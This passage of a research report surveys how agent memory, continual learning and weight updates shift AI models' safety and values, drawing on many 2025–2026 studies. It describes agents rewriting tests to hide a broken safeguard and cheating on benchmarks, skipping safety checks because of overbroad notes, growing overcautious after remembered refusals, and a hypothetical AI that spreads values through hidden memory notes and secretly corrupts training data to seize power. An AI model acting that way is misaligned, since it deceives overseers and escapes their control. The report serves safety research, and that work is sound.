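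Ngo replies that it could. Suppose the gear repairs itself, so that new atoms constantly replace the old ones. It becomes unclear what counts as the same gear, but "the gear that moves the piston" is still easy to define, and the person may come to care about that instead. By the end of the exchange, the two nearly agree. The commenter's claim holds for an agent whose concepts were right from the start, while Ngo's claim, like premise 4, is about agents with incomplete concepts, which includes every real agent.

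The commenter grants that people forget that a shortcut was only a shortcut. Agents that keep notes may do this too. An agent that has to shorten its memory could merge separate notes about being honest with customers, not pressuring them and admitting mistakes into "keep customers happy". Its trained dispositions would still be in the weights, but the note would now describe a slightly different goal.

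Ngo agrees that value systematization is very speculative, and he gives reasons to expect less of it in AIs than in people. Artificial networks have more capacity than brains, so they have less need to simplify. Values can also become narrower with training. An AI that values acquiring resources, and then trains where money is the only resource, may end up valuing only money. An agent that spends months in one job seems at least as likely to narrow its values in this way as to develop a general moral theory.

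*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents will reflect on their values, but acknowledges that several other researchers disagree. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will face cases where these goals conflict, and it may resolve them by ranking the goals. It will also face situations where nobody's preferences are clear. Some developers also ask for reflection. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it genuinely endorses them.

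Memory preserves the result of such reflection, but the next session may start from a one-line note that leaves out the doubts behind it. Herd calls the long-term process "value crystallization", in which an agent's beliefs and values gradually become more coherent. This could make an agent better or worse, and Herd thinks the end point may depend heavily on the order of the agent's experiences.

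### Values that spread through shared memory

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that some values are much more likely than others to end up in a shared memory. While an agent that likes tidy code just writes tidy code, one that wants long-term influence has a reason to give later sessions the same goal, so that they can carry on its work. Such values could become common even if they were very rare at first, and Mallen considers many of them dangerous.

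In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AIs. It usually responds in trivial ways, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it leaves a note about the problem in a memory bank that people can't read. In later sessions, the AI reads the note and cares a little more about the problem. Eventually it may care enough to try to take power from the developer, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data of a future model. Mallen notes that the AI's motives might even be justifiable.

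Whether a value spreads like this depends on the same kind of arithmetic as an epidemic:

new sessions affected per affected session = notes written × sessions that read each note × share persuaded

With some made-up numbers, suppose one affected session in ten writes a note, 50 later sessions read each note, and it persuades 30% of them:

0.1 × 50 × 0.3 = 1.5

The value spreads because each affected session produces more than one other. If the note persuaded only 10% of its readers, each affected session would produce an average of 0.5 others, and the value would die out. A memory shared by many copies has more readers, so it is riskier than a private one.

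Tests before release might easily miss the problem. The value would be rare at that point, and testers can't readily recreate the months of notes that would later make it common.

In 2025, Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses the closest case, a set of chatbot personas that Adele Lopez documented. The personas persuaded users to bring them up in other chats and to post text online that would help other people do the same. They tended to value their own survival, as Mallen's argument would predict, but they needed people to carry them from one chat to another.

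Good values can spread in this way too. An agent that wants later sessions to be honest also has a reason to leave them a note about honesty. Mallen's argument shows that values about how other sessions will behave have an advantage. If value training has worked, most of those values should be good at the start. Dangerous values would need some further advantage, such as making an agent more willing to fill the memory with notes.

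Developers are also in a fairly strong position, because the agent they released was mostly aligned and they can nearly always restore it. They can wipe the memory or split it into separate memories. They can keep it in plain text, although a note may still influence an agent in ways a human reader misses. They can use a copy of the model without access to the memory to monitor the others, though it may not know enough to recognise a bad action. They can also ask the agent itself to check its memory for problems. This should work early on, but an agent that checks a persuasive note may come to agree with it and decide not to report it.

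## What happens to agents' values as their memories grow?

Agents often behave less safely as their memories grow, even when their weights have not changed since release. One coding agent that had refused nearly every harmful request refused only about half of them after reading advice drawn from its own ordinary work. Such results show that memory can undo some of what value training achieved. They are weaker evidence that the agents' values changed, because an agent may have misjudged what someone wanted, or followed a remembered routine without noticing that a safety rule applied. None of the studies shows an ontology change.

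### A coding agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues got this result with SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and condensed what it had learned into strategies. The researchers then put these strategies in the model's context and asked it to write harmful programs. Without the strategies, the model refused 99.4% of the requests and completed 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and completed 20.6%.

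The last two figures add up to 75%, so in a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The fall in refusals therefore shows the agent's willingness better than the rise in successful attacks does.

Shao and colleagues then added an instruction that the memories were "for reference only" and that the agent had to make its own decision. Refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The instruction recovered a little over a quarter of the lost refusals:

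(66.9 − 54.4) ÷ (99.4 − 54.4) ≈ 28%

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. With only ten queries at each check, one changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points, so I wouldn't read much into the exact round. But the logs show that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

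Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. None of the seven models they tested acted unsafely without the history. With it, they acted unsafely 71.8% of the time on average, or 51.4% when they were also given the instruction about references. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned high ratings told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Because the histories were designed to mislead, the percentages measure how easily a model can go wrong and are weak evidence of how often one would in ordinary use.

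### Beliefs, values or attention

An agent's unsafe action can come from a false belief about the situation, a change in values, or a failure to apply its safety training to the case in front of it. Similarly, a nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose may have misread the chart, stopped caring about patients, or hurried through a familiar routine and skipped the check.

Seeing what changes an agent's behavior helps identify the cause, as with the help-desk agent that counted AIs as people. If the agent is acting on a false belief, accurate information should correct its behavior. If it was inattentive, a reminder that adds no information should be enough. An agent whose values had changed would probably keep behaving the same way after both.

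Telling the agent to treat memories as references restored a quarter of the lost refusals. The instruction added no information about the harmful requests and served only as a reminder, so inattention probably explains at least that quarter. The cause of the rest is less clear. A firmer reminder might have restored more, or the strategies might have made the agent care more about finishing a job than about what the job was for.

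The refund agent's new belief was true, since refunds did earn high ratings in the simulation. The agent may have taken the ratings as a sign of what its employer wanted, which would be a mistake about the employer. Or it may have come to want high ratings for their own sake, which would be a change in values. It would have behaved the same way in either case.

Deleting an agent's memory only tests the dispositions in its weights. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with misleading memories, reports that harmful behavior fell substantially when the models answered the same questions without the memory, which shows that those dispositions were still there. It doesn't show that the agent's values were intact, because a deployed agent normally keeps its notes, and a durable preference in a note affects its behavior just as one in its weights would.

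### Experience that teaches agents to keep going

The SE-Agent experiment compared an agent with strategies to one without them, so any long block of text might have had the same effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories of harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then tested them on harmful ones. The agents carried out more of the harmful tasks after gaining experience in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three benchmarks). GPT-4o's rate on one set of browser tasks rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

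Zhao and colleagues then replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. In this version of the experiment, which updated the memory as the agent worked, GPT-4o completed 51% of the harmful browser tasks with its memories and 38% with the extra instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 64% with its memories, 49% with the extra instructions, and 48% with neither. The extra instructions made almost no difference, so the content of the memories caused the increase.

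Zhao and colleagues examined the memories that had turned safe responses into unsafe ones. Many described routine procedures, such as opening a container and putting something in it. Others described actions that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a flame. The agent could learn from these memories how to finish a task, but almost never when to stop.

In some cases, the agent had previously failed at a harmful task because its output was in the wrong format, and the memory fixed the format. This accounted for 39% of the cases examined for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household test, but only 9% on the browser tasks. The earlier failures had made the agent look safe, so its values and attention to safety may not have changed at all.

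GPT-4o gave more unsafe responses when it retrieved more past experiences for each task, even though all of those experiences were harmless. In the main runs, the rate of harmful behavior rose early and then stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, it kept rising.

Deployed agents would also receive harmful requests and remember how they handled them. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agent's memory. When the agent remembered carrying out the tasks, it became less safe. When it remembered refusing them, it stayed much safer but completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse.

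That last result makes it less likely that the agents' values changed. If harmless experience had left them indifferent to harm, a few remembered refusals probably wouldn't have made them overcautious. They seem instead to have imitated whatever they remembered doing. The survey *Always-On Agents* describes a related problem called skill shadowing, in which an agent reuses a procedure that once worked after its surroundings or goal have changed.

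### How one request becomes a standing rule

The models in those experiments are fairly old by late-2026 standards. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and studied how agents write their own notes as well as how they use them.

In the main experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. Liang and colleagues then gave the note to a new session, along with a simulated task that had much higher stakes, such as making a large payment. In each task, a quick look would have revealed a reason to ask first or check further. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet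 acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the kind of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%.

Liang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the original conversation justifies a way of acting, and sc(m) the situations that the wording of the note covers. Suppose the agent relies on the note in a situation x that lies outside sc(H):

- if x is in sc(m), the agent followed a note that was too broad;
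- if x is not in sc(m), the agent stretched the note when it read it.

In the example, sc(H) covers routine clean-ups. A note that the user doesn't want to confirm deletions of old to-do files would stay within sc(H), but a note that the user never wants to confirm anything would also cover the payment.

A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. But agents also misread memories. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases when given only a raw transcript of the original conversation, which keeps the instruction's exact scope. The breadth of a note's wording also didn't consistently predict how unsafely an agent would act on it, so a person checking notes for sweeping language would miss some that lead to unsafe actions.

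An agent that follows an overbroad note has a false belief about its user. It may still want to do what the user wants as much as ever, but wrongly think that the user never wants to be asked. The notes from coding chores had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding, but this doesn't show a general change in values, because a false belief about the user would affect both equally.

This explanation fits another result less well. Some tasks had an optional check that the agent could run without interrupting anyone, and agents with notes often skipped that too. A user who dislikes being interrupted has no obvious reason to object to such a check. The agents had either stopped attending to safety or started to care more about speed.

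Liang and colleagues come closest to showing a changed goal in a variant where the user began by saying to prioritise speed "here". A judge classified 77% to 99% of the resulting notes, depending on the model, as recording a standing goal. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the goal to the original task. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped its own safety checks in 72% of coding cases, compared with 66% with the notes about confirmation.

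An agent that pursues speed in every later session has a new goal in a fairly ordinary sense, but whether it has new values depends on why it pursues speed. If it hurries only because it thinks the user wants it to, one sentence from the user should be enough to stop it. If it would hurry regardless of what the user wants, its own preferences have changed. The experiment can't distinguish these two cases, and the difference may not matter much to a user whose money has gone to an unverified account.

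### Kindness, criticism and cheating

Memories can also change how an agent trades off values it already has. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness rather than advice. In later sessions, agents with notes from that conversation were more inclined to praise the user's work. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem to a better one 84% of the time, up from 52.5%. Other users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, and notes from those conversations had the opposite effect. Opus 4.7's rate of reporting flaws in sound arguments rose from about 1% to 60%.

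The agents seem to have given kindness or rigor too much weight relative to accuracy, which is at least partly a matter of values. They also had a false belief about how far a user's wishes extend, since someone who wants comfort after losing a job hasn't asked for false praise of a poem. The results don't show whether the agents still recognised the better poem but didn't say so, or had come to judge it differently.

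The coding experiments had a more worrying outcome. An agent repeatedly met a correct program with an out-of-date test, and properly updated the test. Then it met a broken safeguard that a correct test had caught. In one case, the faulty program gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. Without notes, the models hid this fault in none of 15 attempts. With notes from ten earlier repairs, they hid it in 33 of 60. In 30 of those 33, the rewritten test required the faulty behavior, so it would fail if anyone later fixed the program.

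This could have happened with no change in values, if the agents assumed that another failing test was also stale. That explanation is less plausible on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification and whose prompt warns the model not to cheat. Opus 4.8's rate of cheating there rose from 29% to 74% after the same harmless repairs. The increase was 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 19 for Opus 4.7, so the newer model in each family was affected more.

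Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, barely changed, going from 18% to 19%. That is encouraging, but memory did affect it elsewhere. When the notes included a request for rigor, Fable 5 reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic's models, and Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes tasks to reveal harmful effects.

### Memories with no bearing on the task

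*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested memories that should have had no effect on an agent's behavior. For example, an agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels, and later has to merge a large product catalog into a live system. The tool offers a quick check and a comprehensive one, and the agent chooses the quick check.

Dabas and colleagues built 105 scenarios like this. They measured the share of important settings that moved in a harmful direction compared with the same agent without memories, and used neutral memories as a control. A neutral memory matched the biased ones in length and format but revealed no relevant preference. The drift is the difference between the two rates:

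drift = harmful changes with biased memories − harmful changes with neutral memories

Across eight models, the rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. This is one of the cleaner results because the neutral memories served as a control, and memory alone did little harm.

However, the scenarios were a deliberate worst case, because a program rewrote each one several times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the drift also came from shared words, such as "quick" appearing in both a memory and a tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped the memories between scenarios to break this link, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

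Dabas and colleagues also studied the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They compared its activity under explicit orders to be, for example, hasty with its activity under orders to be careful, and identified the direction in which it shifted. Biased memories shifted the activity in the same direction as the explicit orders. The model also paid less attention to the user's request and the tool's description. Reversing the shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

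The model seems to have treated a fact about someone's reading habits much like an instruction about the job. It misjudged what the user wanted, and inattention to the task made the mistake worse. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate of harmful changes from 0.50 to 0.33, but the rate with neutral memories was only 0.07. As with SE-Agent, a reminder helped, but more than half of the problem remained.

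A memory can also change how a model justifies its advice while leaving the advice plausible. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models open-ended questions about careers, ethics and everyday dilemmas. Before some questions, they added a fact about the user that shouldn't matter to the answer, such as age, occupation or disability. Another model then labelled each step of the written reasoning by the kind of value it appealed to: social, practical, protective or personal, with eleven subcategories.

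One of their measures lines up the two sequences of labels and counts the mismatches. Suppose a model's reasoning about a workplace dispute goes from protective to practical to social, and with the user's details it goes from personal to practical to social. One label in three has changed, so the drift is about 0.33. Fang and colleagues then express the average drift as an effect size:

effect size = (average drift with user details − average drift with filler) ÷ standard deviation of drift with filler

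The effect sizes ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98, which is small-to-medium to large by the usual statistical conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near the top of the range, and GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 were near the bottom.

Fang and colleagues used a weaker control than Dabas and colleagues did. Their filler text consisted of empty phrases, blank space and punctuation, so they showed that facts about a user change the reasoning more than meaningless text does. A neutral fact, such as the user owning a bicycle, might have changed it nearly as much. However, they also found that major life events, such as a bereavement, had larger effects than ordinary personal details, which suggests that the measure responds to content.

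I doubt this is a change in values. A good adviser who learns that her client is disabled may raise different considerations without caring about different things. Fang and colleagues removed questions where such a fact would be relevant, so the models were probably wrong to respond to it. But the drift is in the reasons a model gives in a single reply, and the same model would presumably reason as usual for the next user.

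### Persuasion, reading and action

Agents that work for long periods also take in arguments from other agents and from documents. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after they debated, faced attempts to persuade them, read, or did research. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, to see whether the models' actions changed along with their stated positions. The table shows how often two of the models changed.

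| Activity | GPT-5: stated position | GPT-5: action | Claude Sonnet 4: stated position | Claude Sonnet 4: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Ten rounds of persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading at length | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Web research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Deliberate persuasion had much more effect than reading, for which the largest change was Grok 4's, at 27.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the debates were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, while the reading and research were about political questions such as gun control.

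The agents' stated positions and actions also did not always change together. When another model argued with it, GPT-5 changed its stated position more often than its actions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. In long conversations, stated positions changed early and actions kept changing later. Someone who only asked an agent about its views could therefore miss a change in its actions, or worry about a change in its views that has little effect on its work.

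Geng and colleagues call all of these positions beliefs, but in this report's terms many are closer to values, since a model that changes its mind about a moral dilemma now prefers a different outcome. Their results are probably the most direct evidence that text alone can change the values a model expresses. Some of the changes may have been for the better, since Claude often declined risky requests and persuaded the other model that they might be harmful.

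It is also unclear which part of the text changed the models' positions. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each political question and had the models read the rest. With conservative books, Grok 4 still changed its position about as often as with the full text, and they conclude that the overall framing matters more than particular facts. But Grok 4 also changed its position about as often when it read only the relevant sentences, at least when there were 50 or more, so either part seems to have been enough on its own.

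Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately after each activity and did not establish how long they last. That would depend partly on whether the agent saved its new position in a note.

### Evidence that agents hold steady

Some studies find much less drift. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes the one most directly about memory, a pilot experiment from April 2026. Tallam edited an agent's description of itself to make it more direct and less cautious, and in some conditions added a memory of 50 questions and answers. Measured by how many characters differed from the original agent's answers, drift from the edit alone was 0.774 for GPT-4o mini and 0.732 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding the memory raised these figures only to 0.829 and 0.754.

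Tallam's design makes this weak evidence that memory is harmless. The 50 items were generic technical questions, chosen to be unrelated to the test, so they gave the agent no reason to change its priorities. The measure also can't go above 1, so it had little room to rise further once the edit had cut GPT-4o mini's answers to about a third of their original length.

A second measure, which compares the meaning of the answers and depends less on their length, gives a different impression:

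| What the agent had | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited description | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description and memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description and memory | 0.149 | 0.145 |

Here the memory added 28% to the drift for GPT-4o mini and 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the last row, an irrelevant memory moved the original agent about as far as the edit did, which is even odder. This may be mostly noise. Tallam compared each of the original agent's answers with itself, which gives a drift of exactly zero, so the experiment doesn't measure how much two answers from an unchanged agent differ. If they typically differed by, say, 0.10, most of the drift in the table would be ordinary variation. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of any change in the context.

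An earlier experiment in the same paper used memories that did matter, in which users rewarded speed and confidence. A judge model scored how strongly GPT-4.1 mini showed the edited personality. It gave 2.0 to the original agent and 7.0 to the edited one, with or without memories. When Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place, the score fell only to 5.4:

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

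Memory seemed to add nothing while the edit was in place, but after the edit was removed, about two-thirds of the change remained. The experiment had only five tasks, though, and the agent might reasonably have concluded from its memories that its users liked quick answers.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Changing the file that described an agent's personality had a large effect, with average post length ranging from 9 to 261 words. Memory settings had a smaller effect, with no consistent direction. Among the cautious agents, the one with a memory visited fewer communities than the one without, but among the freer agents it visited more. Each setting had only one agent, so chance could explain this difference. The study measured style and choice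 of topic, so an agent could have become less honest without affecting the results.

*Drift No More?* (2025) gives a reason to think that drift within a conversation won't grow forever. In its experiments, models moved away from the user's instructions over many turns, but the drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered the level. The explanation is that old influences fade as new ones arrive. In a simplified version:

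drift next turn = a × drift now + b

Here a is the share of the drift that carries over from one turn to the next, and b is the amount each turn adds. If a is below 1, the drift settles at b ÷ (1 − a). With made-up values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, it would settle at 0.25. Persistent memory is meant to keep information from fading. If it raised a to 0.95 and b stayed the same, the drift would settle at 1, four times as high.

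The strongest recent models also resist pressure quite well. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with tools, found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of unsafe tasks. On the benchmark's measure of repeated attempts, Sol's failure rate rose from 3% for one attempt to 8% for five, while GPT-4o's rose from 23% to 42%. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had agents manage a fictional hedge fund with the goal of maximising profits, and most of the newest models kept to that goal under pressure.

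When those same models received a record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted in the same direction. This matters for agents that share a memory, and for HunterJay's suggestion that each new model should inherit its predecessor's notes. A model that would never have drifted by itself might do so after reading an older model's notes.

### Whether any agent's concepts changed

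These experiments hardly test premise 4, which concerns values that fail to follow a changed world model. The agents drifted while using concepts they already had. The refund agent knew what a refund was before and after round 60, and an agent that hid a broken safeguard didn't need a new idea of what a test is. This kind of drift would be a problem even if agents' concepts never changed.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines something closer to a change of concept in agents that turn past work into reusable skills. For example, an agent might do a job labelled "monitoring" that involves secretly collecting people's data, and save the method as its skill for monitoring. When somebody later asks for ordinary monitoring of a server, the agent applies the same unsafe method. The study counts this as a failure only if the saved skill keeps the label and the unsafe method together. It also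 examines skills that no longer distinguish between safe and unsafe uses of the same tools.

If the agent now understood "monitoring" to include secret data collection, that would be a mild change in what the concept covers, like the change to "people" in Herd's example. But the agent may just have stored a bad procedure under a familiar name. To distinguish the two, one could ask the agent whether a particular case of secret data collection counts as monitoring, first without the skill in view and again after it has read the skill, and see whether its answer changes. The value categories that Fang and colleagues used would not help here, because their labelling model had to fit every step of an agent's reasoning into an existing category.

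## What happens to values when the weights are updated?

Weight updates can weaken or change a model's values even when the training data is unrelated to them. Models that trained themselves on harmless coding problems became less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that learned outdated names for birds began to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. The bird-name experiment comes close to directly testing whether values follow a changed world model, and they may well do so, though hardly in a way a developer would want. Much of the other damage looks like forgetting of earlier training.

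### A gradual loss of safety

Shao and colleagues, who found that a coding agent's memories made it refuse less, also tested models that had updated their own weights. They measured safety before and after training with Absolute Zero, AgentGen and SEAgent, the systems that generate their own tasks. Training made the models more capable. One Absolute Zero model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 64.8% to 74.4%, and SEAgent's success rate in a code editor rose from 13% to 40.5%.

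The models also became less safe. Before training, SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 200 training steps and tested the model every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful help. The share of safe responses fell gradually, whereas their customer-service agent with a memory had failed suddenly.

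Shao and colleagues think that one incident can change an agent with a memory, while each step of training slightly reduces a model's safety. That makes sense, because a note can take full effect as soon as the agent reads it, and a training step changes the weights only slightly. But the contrast may be less sharp, because they drew a smoothed curve through the training results, which would make a sudden drop in safety look more gradual.

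A slow decline is harder to catch. With some made-up numbers, suppose a company updates a model every five hours, or 4.8 times a day, and each update lowers the refusal rate by a tenth of a percentage point:

0.1 points × 4.8 updates a day × 100 days = 48 points

A test that compared each version with the one before would almost certainly miss a change of a tenth of a point. The company would have to compare new versions with the original release.

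Bad data doesn't seem to be the cause. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that one Absolute Zero model had written for itself, and found ordinary coding tasks with nothing openly harmful in them. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the correct solutions. This copy gave safe responses 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. So harmless data can reduce safety, and the training method matters a good deal.

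Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage in another Absolute Zero model with preference training on 1,000 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. Its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, or 13 more safe responses out of 400 if the test was HarmBench. The model was still less safe than before it trained itself. But 1,000 pairs is very little value training, and a developer who used a hundred times as many might do much better.

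Some of these results are hard to treat as a loss of trained values, because some of the Absolute Zero models started as base models, which have had little deliberate value training. AgentGen is a better comparison with a deployed agent because it started from a version of Llama that had been through ordinary post-training. It also became less safe.

### Insecure code and old bird names

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in seemingly unrelated areas. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security holes. When the work appeared in *Nature*, Nature Asia (2026) reported that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original model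 gave none. Nature Asia also reported that it was still unclear how the bad behavior spread from one task to others.

Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In their most informative control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Without the course framing, the code had suggested a programmer who was willing to harm the user.

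*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by Betley and colleagues that used training data that was merely out of date. They trained a model on old-fashioned names for birds, and it came to behave as if it were in the 19th century. A list of bird names gives no date and doesn't describe how people should behave, so the model had generalised from a few obsolete words to a whole era.

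According to Premise 4, values don't follow a changed world model by themselves. To test this, a researcher would have to change what a model takes to be true, give it no feedback on its values, and see whether its preferences change. The bird names nearly meet these conditions. If a model trained on them also changed its answer on, say, whether women should vote, the change must have come through something the model inferred about its situation. The insecure code is a poorer test because the examples show somebody behaving badly.

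The 19th-century behavior seems fairly easy to produce. Ye and colleagues built a program that searches for harmless-looking training data with unexpected effects, and one of its targets was a model that answers as if it lives in that century. Each dataset contained about 150 questions and answers, and the search tested them on a small model. Of the datasets that produced the 19th-century behavior, 85% also produced it in all five other models tested. However, the target behavior often appeared at modest rates, and a single score for answering as if in the past doesn't separate a model's beliefs about the date from its moral views.

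A related experiment shows a change in values more clearly, though it did not update the weights. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless facts about Hitler's life into the context window of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. After about six facts, it identified itself as Hitler half the time.

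The facts changed what the model took to be true about itself, and its values also changed, even though it received no feedback on them. Taken at face value, this counts against premise 4, but it should not reassure a developer. A person who woke up in 1850 would realise the year had changed and still oppose slavery, because she would apply her old values to her new situation. The model that took itself to be Hitler seems instead to have replaced its values with those its training data associates with him.

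Anthropic's *The persona selection model* suggests why. It proposes that a language model can be viewed as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. The model also learns to simulate many other characters from its training text. On this view, training on bird names from the 1800s makes the model more likely to simulate a character from that period. That character has its own beliefs and values, so the model's beliefs and values change together, and neither change has to cause the other.

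If that is right, these experiments are less like an ontological crisis than they first appear. The model already had the concept of the 19th century and an idea of how people thought then, so unlike the diamond maximizer, it didn't have to work out what its values meant in terms of new concepts. But a deployed agent could still pick up the wrong character from its work. An agent that spends months updating an insurance company's oldest files, and then trains on that work, might adopt the outdated attitudes in those files as well as learn the names of discontinued policies.

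### How deeply an implanted belief takes hold

A model that says it is 1850 may not deeply believe it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the year a model states with the ACY, a second measure of the year it works from. Telling recent Gemma and Qwen models that it was a different year could change their stated year for every target year, but it moved the ACY for at most 53.3% of target years, and for fewer than 40% in every model but one.

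Fine-tuning did somewhat better. Versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fine-tuned on data with shifted dates came within three years of the target on the ACY measure when the target was 2017, 2029 or 2041. For years further away, the measure went back to about 2020. Because the model was small and learned from different data, this result can't show what happened in the bird-name experiment. But it does make it more plausible that a model could talk like a Victorian while much of its world model stayed in the 21st century.

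This matters for values because an agent may act on either set of beliefs. An agent that only talks as if it were 1850 might still use today's laws when it fills in a tax form. If its deeper assumptions had also changed, they could affect even decisions that never mention the date. Asking an agent what year it is wouldn't distinguish these cases, so a good test would also include practical tasks.

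Developers implant some beliefs on purpose, and these can spread too far as well. The Allen Institute for AI wanted its model Tülu 3 to know who had made it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that the model sometimes claimed that the institute had also made other companies' models. The training data contained only 220 examples about its identity:

220 ÷ 940,000 ≈ 0.02%

Tülu 3 had learned a false fact but was presumably as honest as before about everything else. Its error resembles an overbroad note in an agent's memory, except that there is no sentence to find and delete.

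Synthetic documents are a more deliberate way to implant a belief. But Tice et al. and OpenAI used documents about good or bad behavior, so their results don't show how a purely factual belief would affect a model's values.

To test premise 4 more cleanly, researchers could train one model on documents claiming that consciousness doesn't exist, and another on equally long documents about something morally irrelevant. They would check whether the first model used its new belief in its reasoning or only repeated it when asked. Then they would give both models tasks that affected the welfare of people or animals. If the first model reasoned with the new belief and still gave welfare as much weight as before, its values would have survived a change in a concept they seemed to depend on.

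Researchers may also be able to look inside a model for signs of such a change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's internal activity, and that simple tools could use these biases to reveal what the fine-tuning had been about. But an update from billions of words of mixed user conversations has no single subject, so it would probably be much harder to interpret.

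### Learning from live users

Cursor has published the fullest accounts of a product whose weights change through use. Before it applied the method to Composer, it used it for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which Cursor published in September 2025, explain how the company turned users' choices into rewards. In a simplified version, Tab gets 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

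0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance that the user wants the suggestion, is above 25%, so the model learns not to make suggestions below that threshold. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Training on live use changed when Tab offered suggestions, which is a change in disposition, though a harmless one. The reward measured only what users wanted at that moment, which is probably good enough for finishing a line of code. But Composer does much more than Tab, and its rewards have had some unwanted results.

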